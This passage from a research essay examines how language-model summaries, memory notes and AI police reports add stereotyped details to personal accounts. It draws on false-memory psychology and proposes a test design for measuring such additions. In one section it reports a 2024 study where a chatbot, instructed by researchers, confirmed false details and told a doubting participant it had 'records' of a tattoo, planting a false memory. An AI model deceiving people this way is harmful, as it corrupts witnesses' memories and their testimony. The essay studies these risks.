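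*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports the same pattern over successive generations of models. Five separate runs ended with nearly the same kind of language, which had regular word forms and few rare constructions. Filtering for quality at each generation slowed this down.

Gemini also added hope to the texts. In another test, the researchers wrote five versions of a post about changing jobs, one each for anger, anxiety, disgust, joy and hope, and a language model judged the emotion after each chain. Only 4% of the chains that began with the disgusted post ended with a mainly disgusted one, while 61% ended with a hopeful one. The angry post usually stayed angry, but its average rating for hope rose from almost 0 to 1.5 out of 5.

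After 100 retellings, the anxious post was still mainly anxious in 96% of the chains. Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked Gemini to share each final version with a human reader. After this one extra retelling, 27% were still mainly anxious and more than half had become mainly hopeful. A frightened victim's account could change in the same way just before it reaches the person deciding whether the victim needs protection.

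### Memories that replace the conversation

A chatbot's stored memories also form a chain of retellings. The chatbot condenses a conversation into a note, may later revise the note, and writes new answers from it when the conversation is no longer in its input. Suppose someone tells a chatbot the station story, and it stores "User got mugged outside a station." A month later, the user asks for help with a letter to an insurer. If the chatbot now writes that the mugger had a knife, it can't check that detail against the user's original words.

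The note also makes a weapon seem more likely. In the earlier example, the victim's not mentioning a weapon lowered the probability that the robbery involved one from 40% to about 12%. But a six-word note might leave out a weapon even if the user had described one, so the omission is weak evidence. For a model that has only the note, the probability is back near 40%. A faithful note could therefore still make a later addition more likely.

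An ordinary note also doesn't show which details came from the user and which came from an earlier guess. A model working from one has to rebuild the story from what was kept, as Bartlett's readers did. *The PIMMUR Principles* criticises telephone experiments with models for leaving out this step, since the models paraphrase a message in front of them. But unlike a human memory, a note stays the same until the system revises it, so errors can enter only when the system writes, updates or uses it.

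*HaluMem* tests these three steps separately. Its developers invented 20 users, each with a career, relationships, health and tastes that change over 10 to 20 years. They generated about 30,000 exchanges between these users and an assistant, listed nearly 15,000 facts that a memory system should store, and wrote 3,467 questions about the users. In some conversations, the assistant mentions a false detail about the user, who neither confirms nor denies it. A system that stores this detail has added something the user never said.

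GPT-4o judged the results for six systems:

| System | Accuracy of stored memories | False details from the assistant that the system stored | Wrong or invented answers | Answers missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 61% | 43% | 19% | 28% |
| Mem0, graph version | 62% | 44% | 19% | 26% |
| Memobase | 32% | 19% | 30% | 35% |
| MemOS | 60% | 55% | 15% | 18% |
| Supermemory | 61% | 48% | 22% | 24% |
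| Zep | Not available | Not available | 22% | 23% |

The accuracy score gives half credit for partly correct memories, so 60% doesn't mean that a system invented the other 40%. The second column is clearer evidence of additions. Four of the five systems stored more than 40% of the false details, even though only the assistant had mentioned them. Memobase stored fewer, but it stored only 15% of the facts it should have kept. MemOS kept 74% of those facts and stored the most false details. If a chatbot guesses that the robber had a knife and the user doesn't object, the system could therefore store the guess as something that happened to the user.

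When a user's circumstances changed, the systems correctly updated only between 5% and 62% of the relevant memories and missed nearly all the others. These updates involved changes in users' lives rather than corrections of false notes, but the result suggests that telling a chatbot "there was no knife" may not remove the knife from its notes. It is therefore safer to check a note while the conversation is still available.

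The developers also made a longer version of the test by inserting a large amount of irrelevant conversation. Mem0 then stored only 3% of the facts it should have kept, compared with 43% before. The share of missing answers roughly doubled, to 55%, while wrong or invented answers did not become more common (17%, compared with 19%). When the system had lost a fact, it more often omitted the answer than gave a wrong or invented one.

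This is encouraging, but a question such as "What is Barbara's job title now?" makes the missing fact obvious, and the model can reply that it doesn't know. Someone who requests a letter about a robbery doesn't ask whether there was a weapon. *HaluMem* also doesn't record how many of the false memories and answers followed a stereotype about the person or event.

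## How an added detail changes what people remember

The usual safeguard against added details is a human check, such as an officer's review of a Draft One report or a witness's reading of a statement before signing it. This relies on someone who was there recognising the added detail. But reading a retelling can change what that person remembers. The victim in the station account might overlook the added knife when reading the statement, then sincerely describe it to a lawyer a month later.

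### The stop sign and the yield sign

In the *misinformation effect*, people come across false information about an event they witnessed and later report it as their own memory. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw the car waiting at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign". For 100 students, this question named the wrong sign. After 20 minutes on another task, the students tried to pick out the slide they had seen. Of those whose question named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question named the wrong one.

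This difference overstates the harm, because the accurate question reminded the first group of the right sign. In a second experiment, with three groups of 30, one group was asked a question that mentioned no sign. That group chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 70% for the reminded group and 43% for the misled one.

The misled students might have remembered the right sign but gone along with the questionnaire. To check, the researchers explained the study's purpose and asked each student which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong slide, only two got both answers right. FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists a successful repetition by Wiechert and colleagues in 2025.

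Unlike the wrong sign, which replaces a true detail, the knife fills a gap. Other experiments are closer to that case. In a 1975 experiment, Loftus asked people how fast a car in a film had been going when it passed a barn. The film had no barn, but the question made people more likely to report having seen one.

People can also supply the false detail themselves. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1974 experiment in which people watched a film of a car accident, then read a question about how fast the cars were going when they either "hit" or "smashed into" each other. A week later, those who had read "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, although the film showed none and the question had not mentioned any. A retelling that replaces "told me to hand over my phone" with "violently robbed me" might therefore lead a victim to remember a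 weapon, even if the retelling doesn't mention one.

### Whether the true memory survives

McCloskey and Zaragoza objected in 1985 that such results don't show any damage to the original memory. Tversky and Tuchin explain the objection in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony* (1989), using slides of a repairman stealing from an office. One slide shows a can of Coke on a desk, but a text that people read afterwards calls it 7-Up. People then choose between Coke and 7-Up.

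Suppose that 40 out of 100 people remember the Coke, whether or not they read the misleading text. The other 60 never noticed the can or have forgotten it. If nobody misleads them, they guess, and half of them guess correctly. If the text misleads them, some will remember the 7-Up from the text and choose that. The numbers here are invented:

| Group | Remember the Coke | Remember only the 7-Up | Guess | Correct answers |
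|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not misled | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| Misled | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40 + 15 = 55 |

The misled group does worse even though the text has not made anyone forget the Coke. McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore replaced the 7-Up in the test with Sunkist, a brand that was not in the slides or the text. People who remember only the 7-Up now have to guess, so both groups should get 70 right unless the text has weakened the memory of the Coke. In McCloskey and Zaragoza's experiments, the two groups did equally well.

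Tversky and Tuchin replied that people can pass this test without remembering the Coke, as long as they know they didn't see a Sunkist. They had 72 students judge each soft drink and magazine separately as seen or not seen. Of the misled students, 43% recognised the true item, compared with 65% of the others. Both groups rejected the new item 76% of the time, so the misleading text had not made students generally worse at judging what they hadn't seen. But 62% of the misled students said they had seen the item from the text, and those who made this mistake were more confident than those who correctly rejected it.

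Nineteen percent of the misled students accepted both the true item and the false one, which is good evidence that a person can hold both memories at once. Tversky and Tuchin think the false memory usually makes the true one harder to retrieve, though they can't rule out that it sometimes overwrites the true one.

This dispute matters little for a signed statement, which includes the knife whether the victim believed the text, forgot what happened or read too quickly. It matters much more if someone interviews the victim again. If the original memory survives, an interviewer may be able to recover it by asking the victim to set the statement aside and describe only what they saw. If it doesn't, the victim will sincerely report a knife even when questioned carefully, and only an earlier record can reveal the mistake.

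An added knife also differs from a false brand because there was no real weapon for it to replace. A victim who remembers the man and the phone correctly can accept the knife without changing either memory. Knowing that they didn't see a knife should keep them from accepting it, but someone who looked only at the man's face may not know that.

### Checking a retelling against memory

The students in Tversky and Tuchin's experiment had in effect reviewed a retelling. They read a 694-word description of slides they had seen a few minutes earlier, and only one noticed that it differed from the slides. (The researchers replaced that student and two others who reported discrepancies of a different kind.) But nobody had asked the students to look for errors, and the brand of a soft drink is easy to ignore. A robbery victim has more reason to object to a retelling that adds a knife.

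In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false information. The false report impaired readers' memory of the incident and changed how they judged it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Looking for errors and watching body camera footage both reduced these effects.

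The paper calls the two safeguards "largely effective", but the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), calls the protection partial. The results suggest that a reviewer needs to actively look for errors rather than just read and sign. However, the participants had only read about the incident, so they were more like a prosecutor working from a file than like a victim. An event like the one outside the station may also have no footage to watch.

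*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that officers who interview victims are unlikely to correct an AI transcript because they won't remember everything that was said. Transcripts run to about a page per minute of interview and take a long time to check against the recording. The study adds that this much text can make automated summaries seem inevitable. A summary would give the officer less to read, but it would also add another retelling of the victim's words.

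A statement is harder to check after a delay. In a third experiment, with 648 students, Loftus, Miller and Burns varied when the students answered the questionnaire and took the test. After two days, students who had read nothing about the sign did no better than chance. The misleading question did more harm when students read it just before the test than when they read it straight after the slides. Loftus and Sutton's 2025 review suggests this is because people whose memory has faded are less able to notice that new information disagrees with it. A victim should therefore check a statement as soon as possible. Rereading an uncorrected statement shortly before testifying could be especially harmful.

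The same review describes two other risks for victims, stress and repetition. Military personnel who had gone through a harsh interrogation exercise were still open to false information about it afterwards. In a 1996 experiment, people accepted false details about a burglary more often after three exposures than after one, and more often still if the exposures came in different forms, such as speech and writing. A victim who reads about the knife in a statement, hears an officer mention it and finds it again in a letter to the insurer might well take the repetition as confirmation, even if all three mentions come from one error.

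### Whose detail was it?

People who write with an AI system can also forget who contributed what. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people came up with ideas and elaborated on them, with or without AI at each stage, and later had to remember where the ideas had come from. They were right 92% of the time if they had done everything themselves. This fell to 64% if they had the idea and used AI to elaborate on it, and to 38% if the AI had supplied the idea and they had elaborated on it alone. The 64% case resembles a victim telling a story and letting a model write it up, although the study tested ideas rather than memories of a crime. If an interviewer later asks about a knife in the write-up, the victim may not know whether it was in the original account.

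Some witnesses may ask a model to add details. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of a robbery. Fifteen minutes later, the participants wrote a witness statement with either an ordinary version of GPT or one that followed a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses. Some users of the ordinary version asked it for details they might have missed. Such requests may lead the model to fill gaps with details typical of a robbery.

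An hour after writing their statements, people who had used the ordinary version judged the intruder more harshly than those who had used the guided one. But nobody wrote a statement without GPT, so the ordinary version may have made people harsher, or the guided one may have made them milder. The groups were also very small.

### Misleading questions and misleading summaries

The best-known experiment on chatbots and witnesses tested the effect of questions rather than retellings. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop. Before a memory test, three groups answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail, and a fourth group answered none. The questions came on a form, from a chatbot with a fixed script, or from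 a chatbot running on GPT-4 that commented on each answer. One question referred to a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

The table shows the average share of the five false details that people later reported as true.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
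| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People in the GPT-4 group still had their false memories a week later, and they were still more confident in them than the group without questions was in theirs. However, the group without questions made more errors over time, so the difference between the groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16.

The researchers had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to confirm the false details and elaborate on them. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing it. The experiment shows what a chatbot built to mislead could do in 2024, but it did not measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead witnesses by accident.

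A misleading question also works differently from a misleading summary. The question about the camera presupposes the car while directing attention elsewhere, and the witness has to accept the car in order to answer. A summary mentions the knife openly, so the victim can cross it out. But a victim who believes that the summary contains only their own words has less reason to suspect it than to suspect a stranger's question.

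For *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab asked 180 participants to read a news article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and a control group did neither. The misleading chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the misleading summary. According to the abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

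Kohno found that a misleading AI summary made people remember a video less accurately, which is better evidence that a summary alone can do harm. Kohno, Sim and Eiger also looked at the errors in AI summaries of collision clips. The summaries omitted details more often than they added them, and 19 of 20 left out that the car had hit the pedestrian. An omission doesn't directly suggest a false detail, but a later reader may fill the gap with one, for example by assuming that the driver stopped in time.

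Additions and distortions can affect more summaries than omissions do. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), 45% of 120 AI summaries contained an invented or incorrect detail, while 36% left out something legally relevant. These percentages don't show how many errors each summary contained, and the 45% figure combines invented details with distorted ones.

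### Typical details and odd ones

People probably accept an added knife more readily than an added crossbow, but this is an inference from research on schemas. In experiments by Bower and colleagues, readers firmly rejected false sentences but were unsure about usual actions that the story had not mentioned. If a typical detail already feels half familiar, people should readily accept a retelling that states it. The broken glass fits this idea, since people expect it in a violent crash.

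Chan and colleagues found that participants with more interest in crime investigations formed more false memories, and they suggest that these people may have merged the false details with their expectations about crimes. The study can't test this explanation because it reports results for all five false details together. The two details the paper discusses, a car and a tattoo, both fit a popular idea of robbers.

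A detail doesn't have to be typical for people to accept it. 7-Up is no more typical of an office theft than Coke, yet most of the misled students accepted the false item. A detail may only need to be possible and easy to overlook. To test whether being typical also matters, researchers could show witnesses retellings that add either a typical detail or an unusual one of equal importance, and count how often witnesses leave each kind in when they correct the retelling.

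If the inference is right, review by witnesses will leave fewer errors in their statements, but a larger share of those errors will be stereotyped. Suppose the drafts contain ten odd additions and ten typical ones, and witnesses catch nine of the odd ones but only four of the typical ones. Seven of the 20 errors would remain in the signed statements, and six of those would be typical.

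## How to measure stereotyped additions

Readers are most likely to overlook the additions they expect, so researchers can't rely on readers' reports to count stereotyped additions. They can instead write the accounts themselves, so that they know what each one leaves out. For example, the station account doesn't say whether the man was armed, so any retelling that gives him a weapon has added it.

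### The test in six steps

1. Write accounts with known gaps. A hundred accounts of different events are better than one, because a single story may have some peculiarity that invites a particular detail. They should include harmless events, such as a visit to the dentist, as well as crimes.
2. Ask people what usually fills each gap. One group lists what usually happens in such an event, as the students of Bower and colleagues did for restaurant visits. Another group reads the accounts and marks any detail that the wording already implies, so that the researchers can take it off the list. A detail could count as typical if at least a quarter of people list it, the cut-off that Tuckey and Brewer used. An atypical detail, such as a crossbow, is possible, but almost nobody lists it.
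3. Make counterfactual pairs that differ in one cue, such as the robber's name. Each group needs several names, because a model may associate a single name with a particular famous person, a problem that already affected the name-swap studies. A further version with a harmless change of wording shows how much the retellings vary for no relevant reason.
4. Sample many retellings under several instructions, such as a request for a short summary, for a third-person version, and for a police report with a heading for weapons. The model should run at its normal temperature, since at zero it would write nearly the same text each time.
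5. Split each retelling into single claims and check each one against the account. "A young man with a knife stopped someone" contains three claims: that a man stopped someone, that he was young and that he had a knife.
6. Code every addition as typical, atypical or neutral, using the lists from step 2. An addition is neutral if people had no particular expectation about it, such as the robbery taking place on a Tuesday. The coders should not know which name the account contained.

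Checking each claim separately matters because people overlook errors even within a sentence. Zhang and colleagues found that they had accepted some sentences as faithful although one part had no support. "With a knife" could easily be such a part. Splitting sentences into claims mainly helps researchers locate and count additions, and does little to make automatic checkers more accurate. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested splitting with ten checkers in *FaithLens*, and no average score changed by more than half a point.

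### Three measures and what each would miss

The *addition rate* is the share of retellings that contain at least one addition. Researchers can also calculate it for one detail, such as a weapon.

The *typicality gap* shows whether a model prefers typical details to atypical ones. It counts opportunities, where one opportunity is one listed detail in one retelling of an account that leaves it open:

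typicality gap = (typical additions / typical opportunities) − (atypical additions / atypical opportunities)

Suppose the list for each account has two typical details and twelve atypical ones, and a model writes 1,000 retellings. It adds 60 typical details and 60 atypical ones, but it had 2,000 opportunities to add typical details and 12,000 to add atypical ones. The rates are 3% and 0.5%, a gap of 2.5 percentage points.

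This measure depends on which details researchers list, because they could lower the atypical rate by choosing absurd details that no model would add. They can reduce this problem by testing each detail in two kinds of account. For example, a blood pressure check is typical of a visit to the doctor but atypical of a visit to the bank, so researchers can compare how often a model adds it to each.

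The *stereotype effect* is the change in an addition's rate when only the cue changes. If a model adds a weapon to 4% of retellings with one name and 2% with another, the effect is 2 percentage points. Reporting both rates is useful because a 2-point increase doubles a rate of 2% but barely changes a rate of 50%.

Here are invented results for three models, using the same list of two typical and twelve atypical details:

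| Model | Addition rate | Typicality gap | Weapon added, first name | Weapon added, second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 0 points | 1% | 1% |
| B | 12% | 7 points | 8% | 8% |
| C | 3% | 1.5 points | 4% | 2% |

Models A and B have the same addition rate, but A mostly adds odd details that a reader might catch, while B adds details that readers expect. The stereotype effect alone would not reveal a problem with B, although B gives one robber in twelve a weapon that the account didn't mention. Model C has the lowest addition rate and a small typicality gap, but it is the only model whose additions differ between the two names.

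Published figures mostly resemble the first column. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public ranking by the company Vectara, which in October 2026 gave hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. These figures suggest that newer models still go beyond their sources, but they don't show whether the models do so with typical details.

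### How many retellings the test needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates of an addition with the two names. The number of retellings needed for each version is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that a test finds a difference only one time in twenty when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that a test finds a real difference of this size four times in five. For rates of 4% and 2%:

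n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

A test with 382 reports per version, the number in Axon's test of its police report software, would have only about a 37% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 4% and 2%. If the rates were ten times lower, at 0.4% and 0.2%, the test would need about 11,700 retellings per version.

The formula assumes that the retellings are independent, but retellings of the same account tend to resemble each other. If a model puts a knife in all or none of its summaries of the station account, a thousand summaries give little more evidence than one. Ten retellings of each of 114 accounts therefore give much more evidence than 1,140 retellings of a single account.

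Researchers should also decide in advance which details they will compare. If they test 40 details at the 5% level, they can expect about two significant differences even if the names have no effect.

### How programs check a claim

Even a small version of the test produces tens of thousands of claims, so people can't check them all. Researchers use three main kinds of program instead.

An *entailment model* is a small model that classifies one text as entailing another, contradicting it or doing neither. Given the station account and the claim "The man had a knife", it should output "neither", which marks the claim as an addition.

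Question-answering methods generate questions from the retelling, such as "What was the man carrying?", and answer them from both texts. Here, only the retelling gives an answer, "a knife". Malin and colleagues point out that a badly worded question or a wrong answer makes the result unreliable. A program that tends to guess might answer "a knife" from the account too.

A *judge* is a language model prompted to decide whether the account supports the claim. Malin and colleagues found that judges usually agree with people more closely than other automatic methods do.

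The judge needs to see the original account. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of ten or more. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of errors a judge finds and the share of correct claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. A small entailment model found slightly more errors than a judge when the text stayed close to its source, but it scored only 52% on summaries, which reword their sources, so it would be a poor choice for retellings.

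Giving a judge extra material can lower its precision, the share of its complaints that are right. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct summary alongside a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article. Many different retellings of an account are acceptable, so the judge shouldn't treat one of them as the standard.

The wording of the instruction also affects a judge's verdicts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven judges checking short answers to general-knowledge questions gave different verdicts depending on whether they were asked if a reference supported the answer or if the answer was correct. The study was about correctness, so asking for it usually brought the judges closer to the human annotators. A test for additions should instead ask whether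 the original account supports each detail. A judge that objects only to false claims would accept the added knife, because nobody can show that the man at the station didn't have one.

Some detectors sample several answers from a model and treat disagreement among them as a sign of invention, without using a source. But in *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found that when a model hallucinated, its ten or more answers to a question all had the same meaning 39% of the time in one question set and 99% in another. Typical details are especially likely to recur, so agreement between retellings is no evidence that the teller mentioned them.

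### How accurate the judges are

The main public test, LLM-AggreFact, contains 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The best average score in November 2026 was about 79.5% balanced accuracy. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company built one of the two leading systems, also report that two fast commercial models, used alone, each accepted about 89% of the supported claims but rejected only about 67% of the unsupported ones. On long news articles with summaries of several sentences, the six published systems with the best averages scored 64% to 68%, while Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 76%.

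Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of this test and another one, because earlier work had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had wrong labels. On the cleaned version, GPT-5.2 scored 86.1 out of 100 and a much smaller specialised model scored 86.4. Si and colleagues also used a different accuracy measure, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the cleaning.

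A judge's agreement with human raters can be misleading when additions are rare. *EJAI*, a 2026 evaluation of an AI system for discussing data centres, compared two judges with human raters on 185 claims.

| Judge | Claims flagged as unsupported | Agreement with human raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 13.5% | 85.1% |
| Human raters | 9.5% | 88.6% (with each other) |

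GPT-4o agreed with the raters most often but flagged less than half as many claims as they did. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with about 90.5% of the raters' labels.

A judge also needs to be tested on texts that weren't used to write its prompt. Kochelka and colleagues adjusted a prompt until their judges agreed well with people on one sample, then tested the same prompt on a second sample. Chance-corrected agreement stayed at 0.71 for Kimi K3 but fell from 0.56 to 0.35 for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview.

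### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

Suppose that 2% of the claims in a set of retellings are additions, and the judge performs like the two fast models above. It flags 67% of the additions and 11% of the supported claims:

0.67 × 2% + 0.11 × 98% ≈ 12.1%

The judge therefore reports six times the true rate, and only about one flag in nine is right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for such errors. Sensitivity is the share of additions that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it leaves alone:

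true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.1212 + 0.89 − 1) / (0.67 + 0.89 − 1) = 0.02, or 2%, which is the true rate. But researchers have to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from a hand-labelled sample. If they estimate the specificity at 88% instead of 89%, the formula gives 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. The correction is therefore of little use for rare additions unless the labelled sample is very large.

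Known gaps avoid most of this trouble. The researchers already know that the account mentions no weapon, so the judge only has to check whether the retelling mentions one. Some evidence suggests that judges do better on this kind of question. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compared a judge with two people on facts from meeting summaries. On completeness, meaning whether a summary contains the facts it should, the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.76 and 0.71, corrected for chance). On faithfulness it agreed with them less, at 0.62 and 0.57.

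Finding additions that nobody put on the list still requires comparing every claim with the account. People can then recheck the claims the judge flags and a random sample of those it accepts.

### When the judge expects the knife too

The judge model was trained on much the same kinds of text as the model that wrote the retelling. If both associate street robberies with knives, the judge may treat an added knife as implied by the account and not count it. The measured addition rate would then be too low, and the typicality gap would shrink most, because the judge would still count unusual additions such as crossbows.

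The stereotype effect could vanish if the judge misses more of the additions that fit its own stereotype. Suppose a model adds a weapon to 4% of retellings when the name fits that stereotype and 2% when it doesn't. If the judge catches 45% of the weapons in the first group and 95% in the second, it reports rates of 1.8% and 1.9%. Applying the same correction to both rates can't restore the difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure in comparing the accuracy of two models. On biology questions, the judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. A correction that ignored this difference identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence.

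The evidence that judges share a writer's expectations is indirect. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed facts such as dates in the passages they gave to models, then asked questions about them. If a model still gave the original fact, it had relied on its training. Entailment models could not distinguish these answers from ones that followed the passages. Qwen2.5-7B's answers from training received a higher average support score than its answers from the passages (0.33 compared with 0.21), although the cited passages no longer contained those facts. The entailment models may have learned the same facts, or they may just be bad at noticing changed dates. This comparison also included only 35 answers from training.

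Researchers can test for the problem directly by inserting either a typical or an atypical detail into each of a set of faithful retellings and counting how many of each kind the judge catches. They should do this separately for each name to get the separate corrections that Fiedler's result makes necessary. About 250 inserted details of each kind is enough to estimate a catch rate of around 80% to within 5 percentage points.

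Using several judges from different companies is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because they may all have learned the same script. Asking a judge to quote the words that support a claim should help more, as long as somebody checks the quotation. The check is needed because, in the study by Abbas and colleagues, the four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the answers that had come from their training.

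Making judges look for errors also seems to help. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, had four copies of Llama 3 debate whether a summary was faithful. They told half the copies to start from the view that it was unfaithful, regardless of its content. On meeting summaries, balanced accuracy was 68% for a single judge, 69% for a debate without assigned views and 75% for a debate with them. Assigning views also produced more false alarms. Like the people who reviewed AI police reports, the judges found more errors when they had a reason to search for them.

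### Cases where people disagree

Koupaee and colleagues also asked linguists to mark sentences that were faithful on one reasonable reading and unfaithful on another. They found 131 such sentences among 770 from meeting summaries, or 17%. The linguists' chance-corrected agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous was about 0.73. An unstated inference caused the ambiguity in 29% of the 131 sentences.

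One of their examples of such an inference comes from a news story in which parents rescued a boy from a pit before the fire brigade arrived. In the summary, they "jumped in and pulled him to safety". They may have jumped in, but they could also have used a ladder or reached down from the edge. This circumstantial inference makes the story more dramatic, as the knife does.

Removing the ambiguous sentences brought every automatic method closer to the human labels. This is reasonable for comparing judges, but it could distort a count of stereotyped additions. People are probably more willing to treat a detail as implied if they expect it, so stereotyped additions would more often be labeled ambiguous. It would be better to label the ambiguous cases separately, as Ding and colleagues do, and report each measure with and without them.

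### Scoring people and models alike

Psychologists used to count intrusions by hand, which kept their experiments small. Chen, Raccah and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding spontaneous false memory in the naturalistic recall of narratives*, used GPT-4o to code hundreds of spoken recalls of four stories. The model matched each sentence of a recall with an event in the story. Then, using examples as a guide, it classified errors as factual conflicts or confabulations (invented details), and put reasonable inferences in a separate category. Its agreement with human raters averaged 0.73, compared with 0.72 between the raters.

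Researchers could use the same procedure to code a language model's retellings, counting confabulations as additions and factual conflicts as contradictions. The category for reasonable inferences would need the most care, because GPT-4o might wrongly put the knife there. An average agreement of 0.73 doesn't show whether GPT-4o makes this mistake more often for typical details.

Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Study of Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*, had GPT-4 judge which clauses of a story a person had recalled. They compared its scores for 30 recalls with those of three human scorers. For each clause, they calculated the share of people who had recalled it, and GPT-4's shares had a correlation of 0.94 with the human scorers' average. Scoring recall is easier than coding intrusions, because the scorer looks only for clauses that are in the original.

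When people recalled the longest story, they sometimes condensed several clauses into one, and GPT-4 often counted all of the original clauses as recalled. Such cases are hard for human scorers too. But a model that checks a retelling against the account might similarly credit the account with details it doesn't state.

Georgiou and colleagues also used GPT-4 to write *lures*, plausible clauses that were not in the story, for a recognition test. Lures could quickly supply candidates for the list in step 2, but people should still rate how typical they are. Otherwise the list would reflect the details GPT-4 tends to generate, and a model that tends to generate similar details would appear to follow human scripts more closely than it does.

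To compare people with models fairly, some participants should retell the account with the text in front of them, as a model does, and others from memory. If people add a detail such as a knife only when retelling from memory, while models add it with the text available, the additions have different causes even if the rates match. Both groups should receive the same instructions as the models, since the purpose of a retelling affects what people add.

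### Tests from 2026 that come close

*Once Upon a Bias* (2026) includes a good counterfactual pair. Models write a bedtime story for "my daughter" or "my son", and the researchers compare the stories over repeated attempts. However, the models have no account to retell, so a story about a girl who looks after animals may follow a stereotype, but it doesn't misreport anything that someone said.

*StereoTales* (2026) also has models write stories, in several languages. Its prompt asks them to reveal some of the main character's characteristics, such as age, ethnicity or immigration status. The results can show which characteristics a model associates with a situation, but not whether it would add them to an account unprompted.

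In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote 300 real personal narratives under three instructions, producing 2,700 texts. When asked only to improve the narratives, all three models used fewer contractions and fewer first-person words. The study measured 13 features of style, not added facts. Someone could search the same rewrites for additions, but each model rewrote each narrative only once per instruction, and the narratives don't come in counterfactual pairs.

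The test by Kotek and colleagues is closer to the full design. Models rewrote short texts that often left a person's gender open, following each of two instructions, and the researchers counted how often the models filled this gap with the stereotyped gender. But the test covers only gender, and each model rewrote a text only once per instruction. To test for added weapons and motives too, researchers would need new texts about events in which people expect them, and a list of what people expect in each event.

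## How to train and instruct models to leave gaps open

A developer who finds that a model adds knives to accounts of robberies can change the model's instructions, how it selects words, how its drafts are processed, or the model itself. Researchers have tested only one of the methods below, a form of adversarial training, on errors that follow a stereotype about a group. The evidence for the others concerns faithfulness in general. That evidence doesn't show whether a method would remove typical details such as the knife, because it could leave them in while removing most other unsupported details.

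### Telling the model to add nothing

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Add nothing that isn't in the account." This is worth doing but isn't reliable. In the study by Ding and colleagues, GPT-5 sometimes drew on outside knowledge despite an instruction to use only the text provided.

Models can change the meaning of a text even when asked only to correct its grammar. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, along with an expert's feedback on each essay. One of their five instructions was to correct the grammar without changing the content. They used embeddings to measure how far each revision had moved from the original in meaning. The models' revisions moved further than the students' own, and mostly in the same direction. The shift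 was largest when the instruction was to complete or expand an essay, but it was still considerable for grammar corrections.

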